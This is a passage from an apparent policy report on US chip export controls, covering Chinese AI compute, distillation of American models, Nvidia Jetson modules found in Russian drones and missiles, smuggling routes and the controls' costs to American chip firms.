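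Chinese labs also have access to more compute than Chinese factories provide. Besides smuggled and stockpiled chips, they use American chips abroad, where Bresnick says ByteDance and Alibaba train models. They also get a lot out of the compute they have. On seven of CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 cost between 53 per cent less and 41 per cent more than the most cost-competitive American model of similar ability, and it was cheaper on five. These figures are based on the prices DeepSeek charges, which could be below its costs.

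Distillation is more controversial. As Toner (2026) explained to the Senate Judiciary Committee, it means training one AI model on another's outputs. Companies often distil their own models to make smaller ones, but American companies object to Chinese developers using false accounts to distil American models without permission. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Washington think tank SCSP, collects Anthropic's published figures on the use of its Claude models.

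| Developer | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | more than 28.8 million |
| MiniMax | more than 13 million |
| Moonshot AI | more than 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | more than 150,000 |

Three American security agencies, including the FBI, called distillation "the core — not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026). That claim seems too strong, because if each exchange produced 2,000 tokens, about 45 million exchanges would give 90 billion tokens, less than 1 per cent of the 10 trillion in the earlier training example. Distilled data could still matter a great deal in the last stage of training, when a model learns to reason, write software and use tools, because good examples of these skills are scarce.

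The largest known distillation campaigns also came too late to explain most of the narrowing in the American lead. On an index that combines more than 50 tests, that lead fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025. The agencies date the distillation campaigns from at least late 2024, and Anthropic says Alibaba's took place in April, May and June 2026. The campaigns may have helped narrow the gap since then. SCSP warns that the index cannot separate distillation from China's own engineering progress.

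Chip controls remain useful despite distillation, because a developer still needs compute to train on the outputs. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* cites Anthropic's view that large-scale distillation takes a lot of compute. Distillation also involves a delay, since a developer can only copy a model it can access, but the delay can be very short. MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release.

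### DeepSeek as a test case

Both critics and defenders of the controls cite DeepSeek. Critics point out that its R1 model nearly caught up with the leading American models in January 2025, although the company had relatively few chips. Defenders reply that DeepSeek trained on American chips, Nvidia's H800s. Nvidia could legally sell these to China until late 2023, so R1 is better evidence against the first version of the controls than against the current one.

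DeepSeek's later record suggests it still depended on Nvidia. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its next model, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips, but could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. China's gap on the combined index widened again to about 9 points by November 2025. The wider gap is consistent with the controls limiting DeepSeek, but it could also be that American companies had a good year.

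R2's failure probably had more to do with software than with chip speed. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and badly documented. The problem may be easing. Zhipu has released a model trained on Chinese chips, and the delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 of them, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. That many chips should be fast enough. If each were equivalent to half an H100 and worked as efficiently, 50,000 of them could do the earlier 100-billion-weight training run in about a week, and a larger model would take longer but still a manageable time. Keeping that many chips working together without errors is harder.

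Other Chinese companies have also overtaken DeepSeek, so its difficulties are a poor guide to China's AI industry as a whole. One of their models, Kimi K3, was only about 5 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the combined index in July 2026.

### Have the controls made China more self-sufficient?

A common objection is that the controls speed up the development of a Chinese chip industry that will eventually no longer need American technology. Huawei's new customers bring it practical experience as well as the extra money that ITIF worries about. Epoch AI describes how this could work for software. As AI labs move more of their work to Ascend chips, they find faults that Huawei can fix, and Huawei can design its next chip around what the labs need. Epoch AI sees only the beginnings of this so far.

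Bresnick replies that Beijing had already decided to replace foreign chips. Chinese leaders identified advanced chips as a strategic weakness more than a decade ago and have spent tens of billions of dollars addressing it. They seek both foreign and domestic chips. Officials have told data-centre operators to get more than half of their chips from Chinese companies, and have reportedly told AI labs to run models on Chinese chips while considering H200s for advanced research. In his view, selling China more chips would help it in the short term without making it less determined to replace them.

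Bresnick's argument is good on government spending but weaker on customers. Beijing could want self-sufficiency for years while Chinese technology companies kept buying Nvidia's chips because they were better. The controls limited which chips those companies could buy, and probably brought Huawei orders that no subsidy would have. That effect, whether or not it is harmful, has largely already happened, so the argument is a stronger case against loosening the controls in 2026 than for imposing them in 2022.

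The two accounts imply different outcomes when Washington loosens its controls. If the controls drive China's push for self-sufficiency, Chinese companies should go back to Nvidia, and Huawei's orders and investment should fall. If Beijing's own plans drive it, Huawei should keep growing. The January 2026 policy on Nvidia's H200 chips was a partial test. Eye on China's *Where Are They Now* reports that Beijing responded by telling customs agents to block H200 imports and companies not to buy the chips unless necessary. This supports Bresnick's account, but Beijing may also have acted this way because three years of controls had taught it not to rely on American supply.

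Goods that Washington has hardly restricted provide a cleaner comparison. Chinese companies can still buy most of the machines that bond stacked chips together. The Dutch company Besi, the leading maker of one important type, reported that China's share of its sales rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the last quarter. In March 2026 the Chinese toolmaker Naura introduced its own bonding machine. China was developing a substitute while still buying the foreign product, as Bresnick's account predicts, though Naura may have expected a ban later.

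The most useful evidence would be how Huawei fared if the US and Chinese governments let Chinese companies buy any chips they wanted for a few years. Nobody can observe this while Beijing itself discourages imports.

### What would China have had without the controls?

China has far more AI compute than in 2022, and its models are closer to the American frontier than in 2023, but neither fact shows that the controls failed. Compute has grown quickly everywhere, and China might have acquired much more without the controls. The gap in models was unusually large in 2023 and would probably have shrunk anyway as Chinese companies invested more, but it might have shrunk faster without the controls.

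Comparing China before and after the controls is also misleading, because Washington kept changing them. Chinese companies could legally buy Nvidia's slowed-down chips for much of that time, and their stockpiles delayed the effect of the memory restrictions until this year. A comparison of 2022 with 2025 therefore mostly measures the effect of weaker controls than those now in force.

The controls explain only part of the compute gap. Kyle Chan told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese labs are short of compute because of limited capital as well as export controls. US private spending on AI is 23 times China's, according to The Next Web, and Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The controls cause some of this revenue gap, since a company without enough chips can't serve more customers.

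But some Chinese companies have money for more chips. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Half of one year's share would buy about 220,000 B300s at $40,000 each. That is roughly 500,000 H100-equivalents, more than half of Huawei's output this year.

The lag formula gives a rough estimate of the effect on models. The Council on Foreign Relations considered a case in which China received 3 million H200s in 2026. Without them, Chinese companies would have about 3 million H100-equivalents inside the country by the end of the year, counting what they had at the start and what Chinese factories add. The H200s would about double China's compute, which on the earlier assumptions would shorten the lag by four months, more than half of the average lag since 2023. The estimate assumes that leading labs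 would get their usual share of the new chips and that they could not already rent as many as they needed abroad.

The controls have affected Chinese chip companies differently. Huawei's chip designers have clearly lost, because without the controls they could still use TSMC. SMIC has lost access to the best machines but gained a large customer that would probably have gone to TSMC. Chinese toolmakers such as Naura may be better off than they would have been without the controls. SMIC or Naura can therefore have a strong year even if the controls leave China with fewer and worse AI chips.

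### How much of the delay reaches the military?

For small attack drones, almost none of it does, because they barely depend on data-centre chips.

China also has more than enough compute for most direct military projects. The data centre in Inner Mongolia could train the 100-billion-weight language model from the earlier example in about two days if Huawei's chips worked as efficiently as H100s, or about nine days at a quarter of that efficiency. The national shortage mostly affects companies that want to train much larger models and serve millions of customers.

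The delay is most likely to reach the PLA through the civilian models it adopts, and it is a matter of months. A late model delays a weapon only if everything else is ready. Suppose an army needs 18 months to connect a command system to its radars and train officers to use it, and needs the language model only for the last six. A model that arrives in month seven instead of at the start causes no delay. This may be common in the PLA, which is short of experienced officers.

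Cyberattacks are an exception, because a somewhat better model can find a flaw that an older one misses, and attackers can exploit that flaw within days. Kimi K3 failed to take full control of any of the 41 test programs, which suggests that the lag is valuable here. The advantage may be brief, since Kimi K3 got further than GLM-5.2, which came out a month earlier.

Chinese military researchers are also using distillation to get around the need for large models. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation analysed more than 60 of their papers and concluded that the researchers were trying to move the reasoning of American models into small systems they could run themselves, according to TechRadar's *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems*. A small model will not match the one it learned from at every task, but it may do well enough at a narrow job such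 as sorting intelligence reports, and it needs far less hardware.

Russia also benefits from China's AI models. Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models* cites a February 2026 CSIS finding that Russian military developers are adapting Qwen, DeepSeek and other Chinese models for use in Ukraine. The developers run the models on computers with no outside connection to process intelligence and analyse reconnaissance, so Russia can use a large language model without having the chips to train one.

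## Why do Western chips keep turning up in Russian weapons?

Russian officers can run a downloaded Chinese model on ordinary computers, but a drone that recognises its own targets needs a modern chip on board, which Russian factories cannot make. Premise 2 in the argument for the controls, that the country depends on foreign suppliers, is therefore much stronger for Russia than for China. But premise 3, that the suppliers can withhold the chips, is much weaker, because small AI modules are sold all over the world.

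### Controls by destination

Russia's armed forces relied on foreign electronics long before the 2022 invasion. Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces weapons, examined a Russian helicopter, cruise missiles, drones and radios in Ukraine in 2022. By then it had identified more than 650 component models from 144 non-Russian manufacturers. Many of the parts were made after 2014, when the United States and the European Union first imposed sanctions over the war in eastern Ukraine. *Silicon Lifeline* (2022), from the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, described at least 450 foreign components in 27 Russian military systems.

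The United States tightened its controls on the day Russia invaded Ukraine, and more than 30 partner countries adopted similar ones. The rules on China mainly restrict powerful chips, but those on Russia cover even simple ones. An American company needs a licence to send Russia a chip for a washing machine, and officials refuse nearly all applications.

Sellers can export Nvidia's Jetson to most countries without a licence, but they need one for Russia. News reports often describe the Jetson as free of export controls. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile*, for example, says that American rules do not typically bar such low-power AI hardware. *900-13767-0000-001*, a product page from the large electronics distributor Arrow, lists one Jetson Orin NX under export code 5A992.c, which covers mass-market products that contain encryption. That code is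 on the Commerce Control List, and everything on the list needs a licence for Russia.

The United States, the EU, Britain and Japan also keep a shared list of 50 customs codes for high-priority goods. The UK government says the allies chose goods that Russia uses in its weapons, many of which investigators had found on the battlefield. It puts chips at the top of the list, with lower tiers that include mechanical parts, equipment for making and testing electronics, and computer-controlled machine tools. Arrow's page gives the Jetson a customs code in tier 3A, which covers electronic components with "a broader range of suppliers". That range suggests why such parts are hard to block, since a buyer who fails with one supplier can try another.

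The list shows exporters, banks and customs officers which orders to check most closely. A seller should ask questions, for instance, about a shipment of listed goods to a new trading company in a country that borders Russia. But a list based on wreckage lags behind the weapons in use. The European Union didn't add controllers used to guide drones to its own export restrictions until February 2025, three years into the war, though both sides had used drones from the start.

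Western governments cannot directly forbid a company in Hong Kong or Dubai to sell to Russia if local law allows it, but they can put the company on a sanctions list, which cuts it off from Western suppliers and often from Western banks. In February 2024 the Council of the European Union listed companies in third countries for trading in electronic components with Russia. The European Union added more in 2025 for helping Russia get around restrictions on goods that included drones and machine tools. In January 2025 the US government sanctioned producers, exporters and importers of goods on the high-priority list.

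### What investigators have found in the wreckage

Most of the evidence comes from the Defence Intelligence of Ukraine, which publishes photographs and descriptions of foreign parts from Russian weapons in its War & Sanctions database. Ukraine has an interest in tighter sanctions, but outsiders can check the markings on a part in the photographs.

In *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles* (2026), Jackson, an American lawyer, counted only nine Nvidia entries among the database's 6,377 in November 2026. Jackson points out that each entry records a type of component in a type of weapon, so nine entries could represent nine weapons or thousands. The finds below have the clearest public evidence.

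| Weapon | Nvidia hardware | First published | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2U attack drone | Jetson Orin module in a Chinese minicomputer | June 2025 | How reliably it finds targets by itself |
| Geran-2 MS001, a version of the Iranian Shahed-136 drone | Jetson Orin Nano developer kit | June 2025 | Whether it chooses targets or only helps with guidance |
| S-71M Monochrome cruise missile | Jetson Orin NX module | August 2026 | What the module does |
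| Molniya attack drone | Jetson Orin module | August 2026 | Whether it chose the final target in a fatal strike |

The database also lists Nvidia parts in the Klyn drone, in reconnaissance drones from the Russian company Zala, and in the Lancet, an attack drone that can circle while it looks for a target. Most of the parts belong to Nvidia's Jetson family.

The V2U drone, which Russian forces have flown in Ukraine's Sumy region, is the clearest candidate for an AI weapon. Odessa Journal's *Ukraine exposes Russian V2U drone tech and supply chain* summarises a Ukrainian account in which the drone's main feature is using AI to search for and select targets. Its computer is a Leetop A203, a finished Chinese product with a Jetson Orin as the main processor. Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone* reports that the drone also has a Russian-labelled router with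 Chinese parts, and that it used a SIM card from a Ukrainian telephone company. The agency named two Russian and two Chinese companies that it says helped to make the drone.

UNN's *The HUR showed the innards of the modernized Shahed-136* reports that Ukrainian forces shot down the MS001 in the same region. The entry in War & Sanctions' *Shahed-136 (GERAN-2) MS001* (2025) identifies the computer as a developer kit, the sort of board a student buys to try out an idea. Finding one in an attack drone could mean that the design was still experimental, or that its makers took whatever they could get. In Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*, Ukrainian major general Klochkov says the drone also carries a thermal camera and a radio modem for sending back data and communicating with a swarm, though a modem alone does not show that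 the drones coordinate with one another.

The S-71M is a much larger weapon. A Su-57 fighter or a heavy drone launches it, and it carries a 250-kilogram warhead up to 300 kilometres. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia's new Monochrome missile* (2026), published on 12 August, says only that the module "may indicate" the use of AI. HotHardware suggests that the module probably processes pictures from a Chinese camera, the Honpho TS130C-01, to steer the missile at the end of its flight. A Jetson would be well suited to that kind of guidance, but the Ukrainian announcement says the camera came from another weapon, the Geran-4 drone, so the camera is not evidence of how the S-71M works.

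Reports also disagree about the module's age. HotHardware dates it to October 2025. Dovhaniuk, in *A microcomputer was discovered in the new Russian Monochrome missile*, gives the date in the Ukrainian database as March 2025, and the Chinese news site ifeng (2026), relaying Tom's Hardware, gets the same month from the chip's markings. March is therefore the better supported date, which means that no more than 17 months passed between the part being made and the announcement that Ukraine had found it in a missile. In that time it had to be sold, taken to Russia, built into the missile and fired, and the Ukrainians had to examine the remains. The controls can't have delayed this particular part by years.

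### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

The most serious claim about Russian AI weapons so far concerns a drone strike on 6 July 2026 near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia. Kramer (2026) described the attack in a New York Times article, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. According to a summary by The Insider, an investigative news site, Russian operators sent the drone towards the station, and it selected a target by itself on the last stretch of the flight. Ukrainian officials and specialists who examined the wreckage said the drone's makers had trained its system to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded, killing three civilians.

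The headline is a little too strong if operators picked the station. The investigators describe a person choosing the place and software choosing the object without human approval. This is still a significant step beyond a drone that follows a target its operator has already marked, because nobody has checked what the object is.

Nvidia confirmed to The New York Times that modules photographed in recovered Molniya drones were Jetson Orins. The claim that the drone chose its own target is less well established and rests on the Ukrainian examination. Jackson reports that the fact-checking site Snopes reviewed the story in November and found no credible evidence that it was false, but gave it no rating because Snopes lacked primary evidence, such as confirmation from Russian forces. That seems fair, because a module can run a target detector or just stabilize video, and investigators would need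 its software to tell which. They can sometimes recover the software from a drone that fails to explode, but a working warhead tends to destroy it.

Better chips would probably not have helped this drone pick out the right targets. Recognising a propane tank takes little computing, and flying into a building is a failure of navigation or training. Controls on computing power do not prevent a badly trained weapon from killing the wrong people.

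### How the parts reach Russia

Nvidia stopped selling directly to Russia in March 2022. Yle, Finland's public broadcaster, examined customs records from after the invasion and found that Russian companies had bought at least $108 million of Nvidia products from more than 300 sellers. TechSpot's *At least $108 million in Nvidia hardware has reached Russia* (2026) reports that most of the goods were under American or European sanctions when they shipped, and that some of the buyers supply the Russian arms industry directly. Many sellers were in China, and others in Thailand, Serbia, the United Arab Emirates and Finland.

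Nearly 80 of the sellers, about a quarter, have appeared on American or European sanctions lists, but a Russian-language account, *российские компании приобрели компоненты Nvidia на сумму свыше €100 млн*, reports that the sanctions came after the sales. Most of the sellers appear only once in the records of Nvidia shipments. Sanctioning such a company after its only delivery does not stop the chips, though it may frighten the company's bank or its owner's next customer. Sanctions work better against a large dealer with a business to lose.

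Two Finnish cases show that trade can be hard to police even inside the EU. nra.lv's *"Nvidia" komponenti nonāk Krievijā, neskatoties uz sankcijām, tostarp no Somijas* (2026) reports that Luminor, a logistics company near Helsinki, supplied Nvidia chips at least once to Majak, a St Petersburg company under EU sanctions. Luminor's chief executive is charged with breaking sanctions, which he denies. Another Finnish company, Finnlife, is listed as the shipping agent for a delivery of Nvidia computer equipment from Turkey to Majak. Its owner says that the company has not broken sanctions and that EU customs cleared all its cargo.

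Hong Kong has also been an important route. Jackson cites a Reuters report, based on customs data from C4ADS, that about $17.6 million of Nvidia goods reached Russia through Hong Kong companies in the last five months of 2023. They included the Jetson TX2, an older module of a kind Ukraine had already found in drones. These totals don't measure how many modules ended up in weapons, because "Nvidia products" also includes graphics cards for games and office computers.

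Yle's total is certainly too low to cover all the Nvidia technology shipped to Russia. Over five months in 2024, an Indian pharmaceutical company shipped Russia 1,111 Dell servers worth around $300 million, nearly three times Yle's figure. According to records, 998 of them contained Nvidia's H100 accelerators. A search for Nvidia products can easily miss such a shipment if customs papers list it as Dell servers.

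At an average of $270,000 each, the servers cost about as much as machines with eight H100s. If all 998 had eight, Russia received almost 8,000 H100s, enough to train the 100-billion-weight language model from the earlier example in about three weeks. That is little computing power compared with China's, but substantial for Russia. There is no public evidence that the servers went into a weapons programme. The exports were legal under Indian trade rules, as TechSpot notes. They could still violate American law under the foreign direct product rule, but India's government has no duty to enforce that law.

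A later report suggests data-centre chips also reach Russia through the smuggling networks that supply China. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia purchased more than €100 million worth of Nvidia chips* cites an investigation by Gamers Nexus, a technology outlet and YouTube channel, into shell companies that sent H100s and H200s to Russia through China. When Jensen Huang resigned in November 2026, the Chinese middlemen reportedly ran short of stock and tried to order from an American dealer, who refused for fear of prosecution. This is a single report on a secretive trade, and it gives no firm quantity.

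### Nvidia's reply

In a statement on the S-71M, which HotHardware prints in full, Nvidia describes the Jetson Orin as a consumer-grade product for students, developers and start-ups. The company says that the modules are not available in Russia and were not designed for military use. It also says that second-hand modules are easy to buy from resellers, that it "cannot track products after they are sold", and that it will act if a customer breaks American export law. After the MS001 find in 2025, it had promised to cut off any Jetson distributor that broke that law. Nvidia did not respond when Yle asked how it keeps its products out of Russia.

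Much of this is reasonable. A company that sells a popular computer in dozens of countries cannot track each unit, and no public evidence shows that Nvidia knew where these modules would go. The remark about second-hand products explains the missile less well, since its module was at most 17 months old. It also fits the V2U drone poorly, because that module came inside a minicomputer from a Chinese manufacturer, which presumably bought its modules new and in quantity. If a module's serial number survives, Nvidia should be able to find out which distributor first received it, even if it knows nothing about later owners.

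### Why a $249 module is harder to deny than an accelerator

SparkFun's *NVIDIA Jetson Orin™ Nano Super Developer Kit*, an American shop's product page, offers a current version of the kit for $249 and rates it at up to 67 trillion operations a second. If these are 8-bit operations, its total processing performance is at most

67 × 8 = 536

or about 540. The true figure is probably nearer 270, since Nvidia's advertised speeds usually include sparsity. The stronger Orin NX has an advertised speed of 157 trillion with sparsity, so its TPP is about 630.

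| Product | TPP | Share of the 4,800 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin Nano kit | at most about 540 | 11% |
| Jetson Orin NX | about 630 | 13% |
| H20, Nvidia's weakened chip for China | 2,368 | 49% |
| H100 | 15,832 | 330% |

Even these modest modules are faster than a simple drone needs. The target detector in the earlier example needs 0.9 trillion operations a second to examine 30 pictures each second. The cheaper kit can do about 37 times as many operations without sparsity, which is enough to run a larger model or track several objects at once. Restricting the Orin series by performance would therefore push Russian designers towards a slower chip that could still run the detector.

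Drone chips are also easier to smuggle because they are useful in small quantities. A large training run needs thousands of accelerators together, but each attack drone needs only one module. Several hundred bare modules would fit in a suitcase, and a shipment of 200 is enough for 200 drones even if the next shipment is lost.

Cost is not much of an obstacle either. Modules for 10,000 drones would cost about $2.5 million at the shop price, or 2.3 per cent of the value of the Nvidia products that Yle traced. If middlemen trebled the price, the modules would still cost only $7.5 million. The extra $500 per drone would matter for a cheap one like the Molniya, but it would add little to the cost of a cruise missile or a long-range Geran-2, which costs tens of thousands of dollars.

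Military purchases are also easy to hide among legitimate sales. ifeng puts annual sales of the Orin NX in the hundreds of thousands or even millions, and a German shop was selling it for €685 in August 2026. An order for 100 is normal for a company that makes warehouse robots. If an unknown company ordered 100 eight-chip servers, the order would be worth tens of millions of dollars and should attract much more suspicion, though either order can deceive a seller.

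### What have the controls achieved?

Russia has brought new drones and missiles into service throughout the war and makes many more of them than it did in 2022. The controls have clearly not stopped it from getting the chips, but they may still have made the weapons more expensive, reduced their number or lowered their quality.

Prices provide the clearest evidence. The Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies found that the prices of Chinese export-controlled goods sold to Russia rose by 87 per cent on average between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9 per cent for similar goods sold to other countries. Comparing Russia with other buyers removes most of the effect of general inflation. After an 87 per cent rise, a million dollars buys Russia a little over half as many parts as before.

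Import totals look much less impressive. The KSE Institute, a research centre at the Kyiv School of Economics, found in *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (2024) that Russia's imports of high-priority battlefield goods in the first ten months of 2023 were only about 10 per cent below their level before the controls. Critics of sanctions can reasonably cite this as a failure. But the KSE figure measures value, and higher prices inflate it. If the whole 87 per cent increase applied to these goods, the quantity would have fallen to

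0.90 ÷ 1.87 = 0.48

or about half its earlier level. The true fall was probably smaller, because the price study covers only Chinese exports and runs to 2024, but a 10 per cent drop in spending could well conceal a considerable drop in parts. The fall need not have reached the arms factories, which can take parts from civilian users, much as the PLA could in a Chinese shortage.

Customs data can also understate imports. Russia imported more than $1.7 billion worth of American and European chips in 2023, according to customs records that Bloomberg reviewed. Russian figures for 2024 showed imports of Intel processors down by 95 per cent, yet the Russian computer maker Rikor told reporters it had bought more than 120,000 processors that year, about 30 per cent more than the year before. An industry executive suggested that the word "processor" often did not appear in the paperwork. Importers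 have good reason to describe their goods vaguely, so a sudden fall in one category may partly reflect a change in labelling.

The evidence on the quality of the chips Russia receives is old and limited. In October 2022 the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that the share of faulty chips in deliveries from China had risen from 2 per cent to 40 per cent as buyers turned to unfamiliar dealers. Faulty chips slow production because workers have to test every part or take apart a finished board to find the fault. But the figure came from civilian electronics makers in the confused first months of the controls, and Russian buyers have had four years since then to find better suppliers.

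Delay is the effect of export controls that matters most for slowing AI weapons, and it is the hardest to measure. Russian engineers may have lost months in 2022 and 2023 looking for new suppliers and redesigning circuit boards around the parts they could find. No public record shows what they would have built without the controls. The module in the S-71M suggests that Russia could get current parts again by 2025 or 2026, though it is impossible to tell from one module how many others failed to arrive.

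The Defence Intelligence of Ukraine says that Russia still cannot fully replace foreign high-tech components with its own. This supports premise 2, as does the number of foreign parts in Russian weapons. Dovhaniuk repeats a Ukrainian count of 35,000 components from the United States, Japan and Europe in the drones and missiles that Russia fired in one night in July. Russia also pays middlemen almost double for such parts, which it would be unlikely to do if it could make them at home.

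Chinese parts are a more realistic substitute for Western chips than Russian ones. Chinese companies already resell Western chips to Russia and make finished computers, cameras and routers that Russian factories can build straight into a drone. SMIC can also make chips of roughly the class that a drone needs. If the supply of Jetsons ended, a Russian design team would have to adapt its software to a Chinese chip, with poorer documentation and fewer ready-made examples. That might take a few months for the first drone and less for the next. China has not joined the controls on Russia, so cutting off Chinese chips would depend largely on Beijing.

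## What do the controls cost?

The controls on Russia have cost Western chip companies little in lost sales, because Russia bought less than 0.1 per cent of the world's chips before the 2022 invasion. China, however, is one of the largest markets for chips and chipmaking machines. Whether the delay is worth what it costs, as premise 5 in the argument for the controls claims, therefore depends mostly on the controls on China.

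### Lost sales

Nvidia's clearest loss is the $4.5 billion it wrote off after Washington began requiring a licence to export its H20 chip to China in April 2025. ITIF gives $5.5 billion, which was Nvidia's first estimate. Nvidia also expected to lose about $8 billion of H20 sales in the following quarter. ITIF objects that Washington changed the rules and penalised Nvidia for having followed the old ones.

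Though large, these sums are now small relative to Nvidia's revenue. In November 2026 the company reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, slightly more than twice the figure a year earlier. At that rate it takes in $4.5 billion in about three and a half days. It forecast $130 billion for the next quarter, assuming no data-centre computing revenue from China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

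Nvidia had no alternative use for the H20s it wrote off, but it may be able to sell ordinary accelerators to someone else if it cannot sell them to China, so that loss is harder to estimate. The Washington think tank IFP (2026) estimated in March that the new licensing policy could let up to a million chips into China, nearly all of them H200s, and examined whether making them would take supply from American customers. An H200 needs memory and packaging that Nvidia could use in other chips. A million H200s at $30,000 each would bring in $30 billion. If Nvidia could earn nine-tenths of that by using the same memory and packaging for other buyers, losing the Chinese sales would cost it $3 billion.

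American toolmakers depend on China much more. China provided 37 to 43 per cent of revenue at Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in their 2024 financial years, up from 26 or 27 per cent the year before. Chinese factories were buying machines for making older chips, which were still legal to sell to them, and were probably also stocking up before the next round of controls. These percentages therefore show how much revenue the toolmakers could lose under stricter rules, but show little about how much they have already lost. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* finds that debate over the controls is more heated in this industry than in any other, and too often lacks real data.

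The newest losses are in cloud computing. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the remote-access rule of 19 November 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Nanos and colleagues write that Dell and Super Micro have reportedly told customers in Southeast Asia that they cannot ship servers already on order. They add that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and that banks have put loans for such projects on hold.

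The $12.58 billion comes from the first two weeks, when nobody knew how BIS would treat licence applications, so some of the delayed business may return. It also measures the value of the business, which is much more than the profit. Some of it is presumably the large-scale renting to Chinese companies that the rule is meant to stop. That part is still a loss to a Malaysian operator, but it also suggests the rule is having an effect.

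### Does lost revenue mean less research?

Critics of the controls worry more about the next generation of chips than about one year's sales. Chip companies pay for research largely out of revenue, and CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* warns that a shrinking share of the Chinese market could make American firms less competitive over time. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) models an extreme case in which American chipmakers lose the Chinese market altogether. In the first year, ITIF estimates, they would lose $77 billion of sales. The effect on research would be

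lost research = lost revenue × research share of revenue × pass-through

where pass-through is 1 if companies cut research in proportion to revenue and 0 if they protect it completely. The American chip industry spends a little under a fifth of its revenue on research. With full pass-through, a loss of $77 billion would therefore cut research by about $14 billion a year.

Losing sales to China should have little effect on research spending at a company with plenty of cash. Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to its shareholders in the quarter it reported in November, according to secwatch.observer, and expects its operating expenses, which include research, to be about $11 billion in the following quarter. It could clearly pay for more research without any Chinese revenue. But a smaller market can discourage research even at a rich company, because a new chip earns less if many potential buyers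 cannot buy it. Toolmakers have more reason to worry, since they earn much less than Nvidia and make a larger share of their sales in China.

The most careful evidence on lost revenue comes from economists at the Federal Reserve and the University of Massachusetts. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) compares American suppliers of Chinese organisations that BIS put on its restricted lists with American companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no listed customers. The comparison runs from three years before each listing to three years after it.

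In the 20 days after a listing, the suppliers' shares fell by an average of 2.5 per cent more than general market movements would explain. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and all 156 together lost about $130 billion. Compared with similar companies, the suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6 per cent and their workforce by 6.6 per cent. Their operating profit fell by a quarter of its average level. Banks also lent them less and charged them higher interest. Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli found in a later study that American mutual funds with more exposure to such suppliers performed worse, so some of the loss reached ordinary savers.

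Besides losing their listed customers, the suppliers ended 50 to 75 per cent more relationships with Chinese customers that were not on any list, and started 60 to 68 per cent fewer new ones. They may have feared that these customers would resell goods to a listed company or be listed next. Within three years, the suppliers had not made up for the loss with new customers in the United States or allied countries.

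The $130 billion is the total fall in the companies' market value over listings between 2010 and 2022, not an annual cost. The estimates for revenue and jobs may be somewhat high. For their main tests, the economists left out 17 cases in which a supplier's shares fell further after a later listing of the same Chinese customer than after the first. This tilts the sample towards suppliers that the first listing hurt badly, although the results were similar, if less precise, with those cases included. The study did not measure research spending. It found no significant cut in investment in buildings and equipment, which suggests that the suppliers were trying to protect their long-term plans.

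Andreas Schumacher's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, published by CSIS, covers the 30 companies in the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, a share index of leading chip companies. It uses their earnings calls to sort them into those affected by the controls and those unaffected, then compares each group's research spending in the two years before a control with the two years after.

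| Control | Rise in research spending, affected companies | Rise in research spending, other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Listing of Huawei, May 2019 | about 30% | about 30% |
| Controls on China, October 2022 | 68% | 27% |

Patent filings also rose faster at the affected companies after 2019, by 21 per cent compared with 12 per cent. The patents for the later period had not yet been published.

The controls probably did not cause the rapid growth in research that the study found. Schumacher's first explanation is the AI boom. The 2022 controls covered the chips and machines needed for AI data centres, so the companies they affected were also the ones whose other customers were spending the most. He also mentions government subsidies, the leading companies' large profits, and the close work with American AI companies and TSMC that the controls did not interrupt. The study cannot show how much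 faster research might have grown without the controls. It could also miss some of the worst damage, because the sample excluded companies that had dropped out of the index by September 2024.

The two studies conflict less than they first appear to. Crosignani and colleagues studied how listings of particular Chinese organisations affected suppliers in many industries, mostly before the AI boom. Schumacher studied 30 leading chip companies, and his most striking result is for country-wide controls during the boom. He also compared group averages without matching companies by size or product. A company could lose 8.6 per cent of its revenue relative to its peers and still raise its research budget if the whole market was growing fast enough.

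So far, there is little sign that the controls have reduced research on AI chips. That could change if spending on AI fell sharply, because the loss of Chinese customers would hurt companies more and they would have less cash to keep funding research.

How long the Chinese revenue would have lasted is also unclear, since Beijing was already trying to replace foreign chips. A CSIS report summarised in Export Compliance Daily's *Researcher Export Controls Should Make China Tech Goals as Expensive and Complicated* (2024) describes a hypothetical in which the United States sells China nuclear submarines. American shipyards would make large profits for a while, and China would copy the submarines as fast as it could. If chips are similar, a forecast that treats sales to China as permanent exaggerates the loss. But if China took ten years to replace American products, American suppliers would still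 have had ten years of sales.

### China's mineral controls
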